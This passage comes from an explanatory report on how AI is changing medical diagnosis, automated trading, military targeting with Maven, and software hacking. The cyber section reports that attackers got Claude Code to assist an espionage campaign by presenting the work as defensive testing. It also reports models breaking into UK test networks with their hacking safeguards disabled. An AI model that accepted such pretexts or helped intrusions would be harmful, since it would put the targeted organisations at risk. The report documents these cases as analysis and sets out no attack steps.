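On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%. The smaller gap is unsurprising, because the journal publishes cases partly for being puzzling, and general physicians see few patients like that. In practice, they would often refer such patients to a specialist. Textbooks and online references alone raised the doctors' score on the hard cases by 14 percentage points.

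EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that Microsoft compared the system with individual doctors, not specialist teams. A version designed to save money scored 81% on the hard cases at less than half the estimated cost of comparison systems, based on simulated bills. The study did not measure treatment or patients' health. Microsoft plans to test the system with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' assessments.

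Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) covers a study in which a language model outperformed doctors on real cases using text alone. Doctors also have to interpret images, sounds and a patient's manner. David Reich, a hospital executive who did not take part in the study, called the technology "quite accurate, possibly ready for prime time", but said it was still unclear how to introduce it in a way that improves care.

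### When a person makes the result worse

Giving the AI's answer to a doctor and letting the doctor decide works less well than one might expect. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

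The abstract of *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, available in The Living Library, puts the loss at a Hedges' g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The loss is modest, but the interval excludes zero. Combinations performed worse in tasks that involved making decisions and did significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text. They gained when the person alone was better than the AI, and lost when the AI alone was better.

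A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an AI system gives the wrong answer in a share e of cases. A doctor corrects a share c of those errors, but also replaces a share f of the right answers with wrong ones. The doctor improves on the AI only if

c × e > f × (1 − e)

Consider an AI that is right in 90 of 100 cases. If a doctor reviewing its answers corrects 6 of the 10 errors but changes 14 of the 90 right answers to wrong ones, 82 correct answers remain. That may be far better than the doctor would have done alone, but it is worse than leaving the AI's answers untouched, even though the doctor caught most of its mistakes.

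Something similar may have happened in a randomized trial with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that doctors with access to the model scored 76% on written cases, against 74% for doctors without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the doctors who had access to it evidently did not get its full benefit.

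Doctors can also trust a system too much. In other experiments that Sánchez reviews, people reading scans became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and training in how AI works did not stop doctors from being misled. A doctor who accepts a wrong suggestion does worse than they would have done alone, and one who rejects a correct suggestion does worse than the AI. Telling doctors to be more sceptical would reduce the first kind of error but probably increase the second.

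Breast screening has had better results. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI estimated each woman's risk and marked suspicious areas for the readers, and the clinics generally used two readers only for the highest-risk scans. Sánchez reports that AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and reduced reading work by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common in the AI-supported group. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died of breast cancer.

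The trial may have succeeded partly because the AI decided where a second opinion was most useful, which is a different job from giving a doctor an answer to accept or reject. Mammography is also a narrower task than open-ended diagnosis, and the trial used a specialist system, so the comparison with GPT-4 can't show which difference mattered most.

### Do doctors lose skill?

Colonoscopy provides the best-known evidence that they might. A doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In a randomized trial that Sánchez cites, software that highlights suspicious tissue on the screen raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

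In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied how experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without the software after using it routinely. They compared unassisted examinations from the three months before it was introduced with those from the three months after, 1,443 in total. The share that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The drop is worrying, but the study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload between the two periods could explain it. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a signal that needs further testing. The software could plausibly have caused the drop. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when the software was on, and someone who gets used to waiting for a highlighted box may search less carefully without one.

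A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, as a convenient substitute for the adenoma rate.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
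|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while the software was on. After it was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from those at the start, when adjusted for differences between patients.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference between the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their patients when researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. This is plausible, but the Norwegian trial is weak evidence about the less experienced doctors. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. The group also had many extra months of practice by then, and any improvement from that practice could have hidden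 a loss.

Another question is whether people who learn with AI ever acquire the skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with the software later performed better on their own than conventionally trained colleagues. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so individual differences could explain much of the result.

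Even a real loss of unassisted skill might be acceptable if the software were always available and made up for it. But in the Norwegian results, experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they would get no matching benefit for any skill they lost.

### Demand for radiologists

Radiology was expected to be one of the first professions that AI would replace. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*).

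Those ten years have passed, and American radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025. Dark Daily reports that US regulators have cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, yet training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025 and many jobs remained vacant. Hiring continued in 2026. An analysis of 4,333 job listings from the first quarter found typical daytime salaries of around $500,000 (Carey, *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns*).

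One reason is that demand for scans has grown faster than the workforce. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026) attributes this to an ageing population and rising cancer rates. Andrew Moriarity, a radiologist, compares medical AI with early self-driving cars, which needed more people to run than ordinary cars. Besides reading images, radiologists advise other doctors, choose the right type of scan and carry out procedures. Many of the cleared models detect only a few conditions. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

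A shortage of radiologists can hide AI's effect on their work, so high demand for them doesn't show that AI has had no effect. If software saves each radiologist an hour a day, a hospital with a backlog will use the hour to read more scans. The result could be different once the backlog is gone. MASAI's 44% reduction in reading work shows how large the savings can be, though much of the reduction came from dropping a second reader, and American clinics generally use only one. Evidence from a single profession also can't show what will happen to employment across an economy.

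### Which findings carry over from games

In chess and Go, the rules define every legal move, both players can see the whole position, and every game has a clear result.

Systems in other fields probably share the weakness of Go programs, and it may be worse there. KataGo's developers couldn't remove it even though they knew the rules exactly, had examples of the attack and could generate as many training games as their computing resources allowed. The developers of a system that handles email or drives a car have to guard against a much wider range of inputs.

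Human help should become less valuable outside games too. If an AI system is wrong in 10% of cases, the formula above requires a person to be more than 9 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. If it is wrong in only 1%, the threshold rises to 99 times. Few people could be that selective using the same information as the machine. But in other fields, people often have information the machine lacks. A doctor may know that a patient has stopped taking a medicine or would refuse an operation, while a chess engine has all the information relevant to its next move. Human help may therefore remain useful for longer in medicine than it did in chess.

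The improvement in human Go play is less likely to carry over to medicine. A Go player can try a move, see at once how the program rates it and play on to find out why. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out. Tournament rules also forbid players to consult a program during a game, so professionals must still be able to play well without one. Doctors can use AI while they work, and nothing comparable makes them practise without it. A hospital could create a similar incentive by scheduling some unassisted examinations and tracking the results.

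The survival of professional chess is a poor guide to other jobs. People watch Magnus Carlsen because he is human, and they would lose interest if he read out Stockfish's moves. Most patients care more about whether a scan is read correctly than about who reads it.

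## What changes when a system acts faster than people can follow?

A system can change a field by acting much faster than people, even if its judgement is no better. The chess program Stockfish beats people on both judgement and speed, but many trading programs follow rules that a clerk could apply by hand. They matter because they apply those rules thousands of times before anyone notices a mistake. After accidents in 2010 and 2012, US exchanges and regulators strengthened the automatic limits on trading. Military targeting has also become much faster, but it has few comparable limits.

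### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as fast. Staff of the two main market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the event in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). The fall began in the market for the E-Mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

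| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had been buying, start to sell as well, and the price falls 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | These traders buy and sell more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
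| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers automatically pause E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are back near their earlier prices |

The fund's program simply aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale by the same company had taken more than five hours to reach that number.

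Many of the first buyers were market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell throughout the day and profit from the small gap between the two prices. They use fast programs and avoid holding large positions for long. When they had bought as much as they wanted, they began trading contracts with one another, which raised the volume without bringing in new long-term buyers. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next, and 1,800 if the same contracts changed hands twice as often.

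*Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), which describes the SEC's part of the investigation, reports that standing offers to buy the E-Mini fell from about 100,000 contracts on the morning of the crash to 15,000 by 2:40 p.m. and about 1,000 a few minutes later. The gap between the best buying and selling prices stayed small even as the price fell, so one of the usual signs of a healthy market was misleading.

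The crash then spread to individual shares. Trading firms told investigators that they had pulled back because prices were moving too fast and they suspected faulty data. Each firm had a sensible reason to stop, but so many stopped that almost nobody was left to buy. Shares in Procter & Gamble, a large and stable company, fell by as much as 36% before they rebounded. Some other shares traded for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled trades at prices at least 60% above or below those just before the crash.

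High-frequency traders got much of the blame for the crash. *The Flash Crash*, a study of E-Mini trading records, found that they did not cause it and had traded in the same way on the three previous days. Berman also rejects the claim that such firms steady the market, because they took as much liquidity from the share market that day as they supplied. In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, of contributing to the crash with large orders that he intended to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders, but people still dispute how much he affected prices that day.

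### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The second accident began with a mistake by one technician at Knight Capital, a broker that generally accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, Knight's order system malfunctioned for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

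The old function split a large order into small ones and stopped when it had filled the total. In 2005 Knight moved the part that kept count and did not test whether the function still worked. In July 2012 the company installed new software that reused the old function's on switch, but a technician copied it to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When the market opened, the eighth server ran the old function, which no longer detected when an order was complete. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades.

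Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior employees saw an enormous position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. That limit was not connected to any system that could block orders. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run the old function too.

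This fault would have been minor at human speed, because a clerk who kept filling a completed order would have made a few unnecessary trades before a colleague noticed. Knight's staff noticed the problem within minutes, but finding the cause took longer, and the system kept trading while they looked.

### Limits that work without a person

Four kinds of limit now address such failures.

| Limit | What it does |
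|---|---|
| Trading halt | Stops trading in one share, or in the whole market, after a large price move |
| Price band | Blocks trades too far above or below the recent average price |
| Pre-trade limit | Rejects an order that looks wrong or would take a firm past its financial limit |
| Kill switch | Cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones |

Within months of the Flash Crash, exchanges began to pause trading for any large company whose share price moved 10% in five minutes. Berman reports that this happened in about a dozen stocks during the first few months and considers the trial a success. Price bands followed in 2013. For most large companies, if P is the average price over the previous five minutes, trades can take place only between

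0.95 × P and 1.05 × P

If the market stays stuck at one edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

Trading halts have since had mixed results. On 24 August 2015, a sharp fall when the market opened set off nearly 1,300 halts, most of them in funds that hold many shares. Traders could not value a fund properly when some of its shares weren't trading, so the halts added to the confusion. In March 2020, during the first weeks of the pandemic, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 halted all US share trading for 15 minutes on four days. Prices kept falling over the month, but a halt is meant to give people time to think and can't prevent a fall caused by bad news.

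A badly designed trading halt can speed up a fall in prices. In January 2016 China began pausing stock trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5% and closing it for the day when it fell 7%. Investors apparently rushed to sell before the market closed, and the authorities abandoned the system after four days.

How well pre-trade limits work depends on how carefully firms apply them. In 2010, before Knight's accident, the SEC had adopted a rule requiring them, and it fined Knight $12 million in its first case under that rule (SEC, 2013). In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order to sell $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but a program sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. The trader had been able to dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all of it.

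### Why markets can stop

The five-second pause worked in the E-Mini market because all E-Mini contracts trade on one exchange. Shares trade on many exchanges at once, and during the Flash Crash the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on. Berman compares this to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits, so that many people can't see. The later halts and bands apply on every US exchange.

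Exchanges can also undo some of the damage. They cancelled the most extreme trades of the Flash Crash. After Knight's accident they cancelled trades in only six stocks and the firm bore the rest of the loss, but the harm was financial, and investors rescued the company within days.

Finally, outsiders can stop a trading firm. Exchanges can disconnect it, and regulators can punish it if it lacks proper controls. This oversight has gaps. Barnes notes in *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight* that an SEC report discussed how futures trading affects share prices but did not address joint supervision of the two markets, even though the Flash Crash had spread from one to the other.

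### Maven and the war in Iran

War offers none of these advantages. Palantir's Maven Smart System software combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to suggest targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven also included Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude.

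The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Speed also protected American crews. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said that intelligence now reached the cockpit in two or three seconds, down from 20 or 30 minutes.

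There is less evidence that the system's judgments are good. In Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The software may have improved since, but on those figures its advantage was speed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that the software's early use in Somalia reduced harm to civilians. Civilian harm increased after Maven was introduced, though that alone doesn't show that Maven caused the increase.

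### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit a girls' school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that 156 civilians were killed, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. US officials have told several news organisations that American forces were responsible, but the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November.

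The school stood beside a naval base, and US intelligence on the site was out of date. An analyst had noticed changes there years earlier, but the note was in a system that did not share data with the others, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

Whether AI contributed is disputed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that human error was more likely. Sources gave a similar account in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg that investigators had listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with old satellite images and staffing cuts. Erfan (2026) summarizes Bloomberg's report in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike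 on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but the headline goes further than the findings.

Claude's role is also unclear. The New York Times wrote that the model helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets, whereas The Decoder says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike.

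These accounts can be reconciled, because software can work as designed and still pass on old information, and people can trust the result too readily. Militaries also make such mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. But AI can increase the number of targets a military strikes before anyone discovers that its information is wrong.

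### How long a reviewer has

The usual safeguard is that a person approves each strike. The time available for each target is

T = (R × H × 60) / N

where T is in minutes, R is the number of reviewers, H is the hours each one works and N is the number of targets. The military has not published the number of reviewers, so suppose there were 20, each working a 12-hour shift. For 1,000 targets in a day, they would have 14.4 minutes per target. If two people had to approve each one separately, that would fall to 7.2 minutes. At the average pace over the 38 days, about 342 targets a day, a single reviewer would have 42 minutes.

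The first-day figure may be too low, because planners had chosen some of the targets well before the war. But Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites a *Washington Post* report that hundreds of locations were added to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before it, and reviewers also spend time on targets they reject. If a proper check took two hours, 1,000 targets would need 167 people each working a 12-hour shift.

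When time is short, approving a suggestion is easier than rejecting it. A reviewer can approve in seconds but needs a reason to reject, and finding one may mean searching old reports or asking for a new photograph. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, calls the time available to reviewers "exceedingly small" and expects mistakes. Reviewers still give formal approval but have little chance of changing the outcome.

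Giving reviewers more time would not be enough by itself. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the Minab site was military unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. A second reviewer looking at the same file will probably make the same mistake, so a useful check needs a separate source of information.

### What armies could borrow from markets

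An army can't copy a market-wide trading halt, because the two sides in a war share no exchange that could pause the fighting. Nobody can reverse a missile strike, and no outside regulator can suspend a targeting system. Governments are still negotiating rules for autonomous weapons. Brian Hudson argues in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause and an independent audit, even after grave harm to civilians.

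Allies may not want an outsider to be able to switch off their military AI. A kill switch would reassure a market regulator, but to an ally it looks like a way for Washington to disable its defences. *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (Fox and Lion, 2026) reports that a Palantir executive has assured users that neither the company nor the US government can switch off NATO's version of Maven.

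Pre-trade limits are easier to copy, because a broker can apply them to its own orders without anyone else's cooperation. A military could likewise make its software block any target whose images are older than a set age, or whose location matches a school or hospital in another database, until someone has investigated. After Minab, US Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Such checks take time, and a mobile missile launcher may move while an analyst looks for a newer photograph. That is a strong reason to exempt urgent targets, but hardly a reason to exempt a building that has stood in the same place for years.

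## What has machine skill at hacking changed so far?

AI has made it much cheaper to find flaws in software and to attack a network, but it has done far less to speed up repairs. By December 2026, a general-purpose model could break into a well-secured test network for less than $200, while thousands of flaws that AI had found were still unfixed. But as of November, British officials had not seen a matching rise in attacks.

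### The life of a software flaw

Most flaws in software are ordinary programming mistakes, such as failing to check how long a piece of input is. They do no harm until someone works out how to use them, and the OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found had gone unnoticed for 27 years. A flaw usually goes through four steps:

1. Someone discovers that the mistake would let an outsider do something the software should prevent. Until the people who could fix it find out, it is a *zero-day vulnerability*.
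2. The finder reports the flaw or exploits it. A researcher normally tells the software's maintainers in private, while a criminal or a spy builds an *exploit*, which is a method of attack that uses the flaw.
3. The maintainers write a patch. They have to confirm that the flaw is real, change the code and check that the change doesn't break anything else.
4. Everyone who uses the software installs the patch. Until they do, their machines remain vulnerable, and the patch itself gives attackers a clue about where the flaw was.

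AI has done most to speed up finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, because an attempt either works or doesn't. Dave Chismon, a technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that this gives attackers an advantage, because defensive work often has no clear sign of success to guide an automated tool (summarized in Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

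AI can draft a patch quickly, but someone still has to review it. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) cites work by the companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can create new security risks.

Installing patches is slower still, because organisations apply them to live systems. A bad patch can cut off staff who work remotely, so Chismon thinks a person has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it. He jokes that some directors would consider a patch that shuts down their computers as bad as an attack.

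Faster discovery can therefore overwhelm the people who do the repairs. If maintainers receive d valid reports a month and can patch only p of them, the backlog after t months is

B = (d − p) × t

Suppose a software project receives 20 valid reports of security flaws a month and can patch 25, so it has no backlog. If AI raises the number of reports to 200 a month and patching capacity stays the same, the backlog grows by 175 a month and reaches 1,050 after six months. Clearing it would take three and a half years even if no new reports arrived. Doubling the number of maintainers would only slow the backlog's growth to 150 a month. Fixing the worst flaws first would help more. If one report in ten is serious, the original team can fix all 20 serious flaws each month, provided it can quickly tell which ones they are.

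### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, an Anthropic tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made a handful of important decisions in each attack.

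The attackers had tricked the model into helping by presenting the work as defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. They relied mainly on ordinary hacking tools rather than new flaws, so the model's main benefit was to save them labour. The model also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Some outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for anyone to verify its account.

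### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic began Project Glasswing, its scheme to use Mythos Preview for defence, in April 2026. One clear success was at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which used the model to find 271 vulnerabilities and fixed them, according to the security expert Bruce Schneier, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*

The project's overall results are harder to judge because the published counts measure different things. The Hacker News reports Anthropic's own totals. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, analyses Anthropic's public ledger of its findings. It also searches for Anthropic's discoveries among CVEs, the entries in the standard catalogue of publicly known flaws.

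| What the figure counts | Period (2026) | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Verified flaws that Glasswing partners found, based on a survey | April–July | at least 129,000 |
| Verified flaws from Anthropic's scans of open-source software | April–October | 5,500 |
| Findings in Anthropic's ledger | to 2 November | 37,966 |
| Ledger findings that Anthropic has made public | to 2 November | 7,349 |
| Ledger findings that Anthropic has marked as fixed | to 2 November | 217 |
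| CVEs that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic | to early November | 442 |
| Traced CVEs that attackers are known to have exploited | to early November | 2 |

More than 33,000 of the verified flaws have so far received a high or critical severity rating. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because only some of its partners answered the survey. But these totals measure discoveries, which protect people only after someone fixes the flaws.

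In early September, about 92% of the findings in the ledger had not reached the people who could fix them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings, of which Anthropic had reported 2,096 to maintainers and marked 202 as fixed. Over the next eight weeks, the ledger gained 11,813 findings and 15 fixes.

Part of the delay came from having people check each finding before reporting it, which Anthropic has acknowledged couldn't keep up. In October the company launched a scanning service for open-source projects that leaves more of this checking to their maintainers. In early results at curl, a widely used program for transferring data, maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. That makes 24% of the assessed reports genuine, compared with the 94.2% given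 in Anthropic's ledger. One project can't establish the overall rate, and curl may have fewer flaws left to find than most, but volunteers have to spend time on false reports as well as real ones.

VulnCheck calls the number of fixes "a staggering failure". The true number is probably higher than the 217 in Anthropic's ledger, because Anthropic updates the ledger infrequently and VulnCheck traced 442 catalogued flaws to the company, about twice as many. Even 442 is only about 1% of the findings.

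Delay also makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. The ledger listed two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. When another defender finds a flaw first, the only loss is some wasted effort, but an attacker with a capable model could find it too.

### The UK's hardest test network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks used to measure skill at attack or defence. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, by dig.watch, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's full attack simulations. A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10, and an attack on a simulated industrial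 control system in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

The Last Ones was a small, weakly defended network with a route its designers had planted for models to find. Its successor, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AFP's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a simulation of a company that produces sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the results, which AISI published on 1 December.

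| OpenAI model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

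GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in a row are unlikely to be luck. A model with a true success rate of 78% on this network would succeed 12 times out of 12 only about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so Astra's true rate is probably higher than 78%. The low price is also more meaningful than the $50 for the run that found the OpenBSD flaw, because here there were no failed runs to add to the cost.

However, the test was easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally restrict hacking, so the result doesn't show what the public could do with the model. It is more relevant to someone who gets around the safeguards or steals the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model more access than intended at the start. A real company might have noticed 15 hours of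 experiments, and an intruder who has to stay hidden can't try everything. The extra access makes it unclear how often the model would have succeeded from the intended starting point.

Tests on real products suggest that the newest models still have limits. The security company Irregular gives models concrete goals for attacking real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

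### How well the sceptics' objections have held up

Several critics argued in April that Anthropic had exaggerated the importance of Mythos Preview. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that the model had faced an easier task than a real attacker would. Its testers had turned off sandboxing, which confines a program so that a flaw in it can't easily affect the rest of the computer. He considered the result a proof of concept rather than an immediate threat.

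That was a fair reading of the evidence in April, and the lack of a visible surge in attacks since then supports it. Zero Energy has weakened the objection, because the models got through defences that followed many recommended practices. But a test with an alert security team would be more informative. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders, because current models may soon solve every test that lacks them.

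Another objection was that smaller, cheaper models could do the same work. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport cites an experiment by Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle. Fort tested eight existing models on a flaw Anthropic had publicized in the FreeBSD operating system, and all eight found it. Newport also cites a statement by the head of the AI company Hugging Face as separate evidence, but a reader commented that it referred to the same experiment.

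Aisle acknowledged in its report that it had given the models the flawed function directly, often with a hint about what to look for. It described their performance as an upper limit on what they would achieve in a fully autonomous search. Aisle argued that a well-designed system would narrow the search in a similar way, but the experiment did not test that step.

Searching a whole program is much harder than examining one suspicious part of it. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one of them contains a serious flaw. A model that always recognizes the flaw but also flags 2% of the sound functions would produce about 200 false alarms along with the one real finding. It would pass a test like Aisle's but be of little use to a maintainer.

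Later results support a weaker version of the objection. Schneier notes that AISI found GPT-5.5, which was already on general release, comparable to Mythos Preview. AISI also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were closer to the best models than in 2025, when they had been 6 to 10 months behind. But it warned that this finding couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Zero Energy shows that the choice of model can still matter a lot, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and its successors never failed a completed run.

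Marcus and Newport also thought Mythos Preview was only an incremental improvement. Newport points out that GPT-4 could already exploit many known flaws in 2024, and that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 unknown ones before Mythos Preview appeared. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on one security benchmark, up from 66.6% for Opus 4.6, a gain he calls "solid incremental progress".

He was right that the skill had been developing for years, and whether Mythos Preview was ahead of the existing trend depends on how one measures it. But a small gain on short tasks can make a large difference to a long attack. If a model succeeds at each step with probability q, and the steps are independent, it completes a 32-step attack with probability q³². At 95% per step it finishes 19% of the time, and at 99%, 72% of the time. Real steps are not independent, because a model can often retry a failed one,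 but the same effect helps explain how a model that succeeds occasionally can come to succeed routinely after a modest gain in reliability.

Newport's broader advice was to discount AI companies' claims until someone independent has checked them. In independent checks since April, AISI confirmed that the models are very good at hacking, but VulnCheck found far fewer repairs than the Glasswing announcement might have led people to expect.

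### How much damage attackers have done

AI-assisted attacks are known to have done much less damage than AI's demonstrated hacking ability would suggest. Martin reported in September that software makers had issued record numbers of patches since June, but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC took the same view in its annual report, which *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) covered on 3 November.

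VulnCheck treats the low number of exploited flaws, 2 out of 442, as evidence that the danger was overstated. The number is good evidence that Glasswing's discoveries have not helped attackers, but weaker evidence about what attackers can do with AI, because a flaw that a criminal discovers wouldn't appear on a list of Anthropic's findings. Attackers also use only a small share of catalogued flaws in any year.

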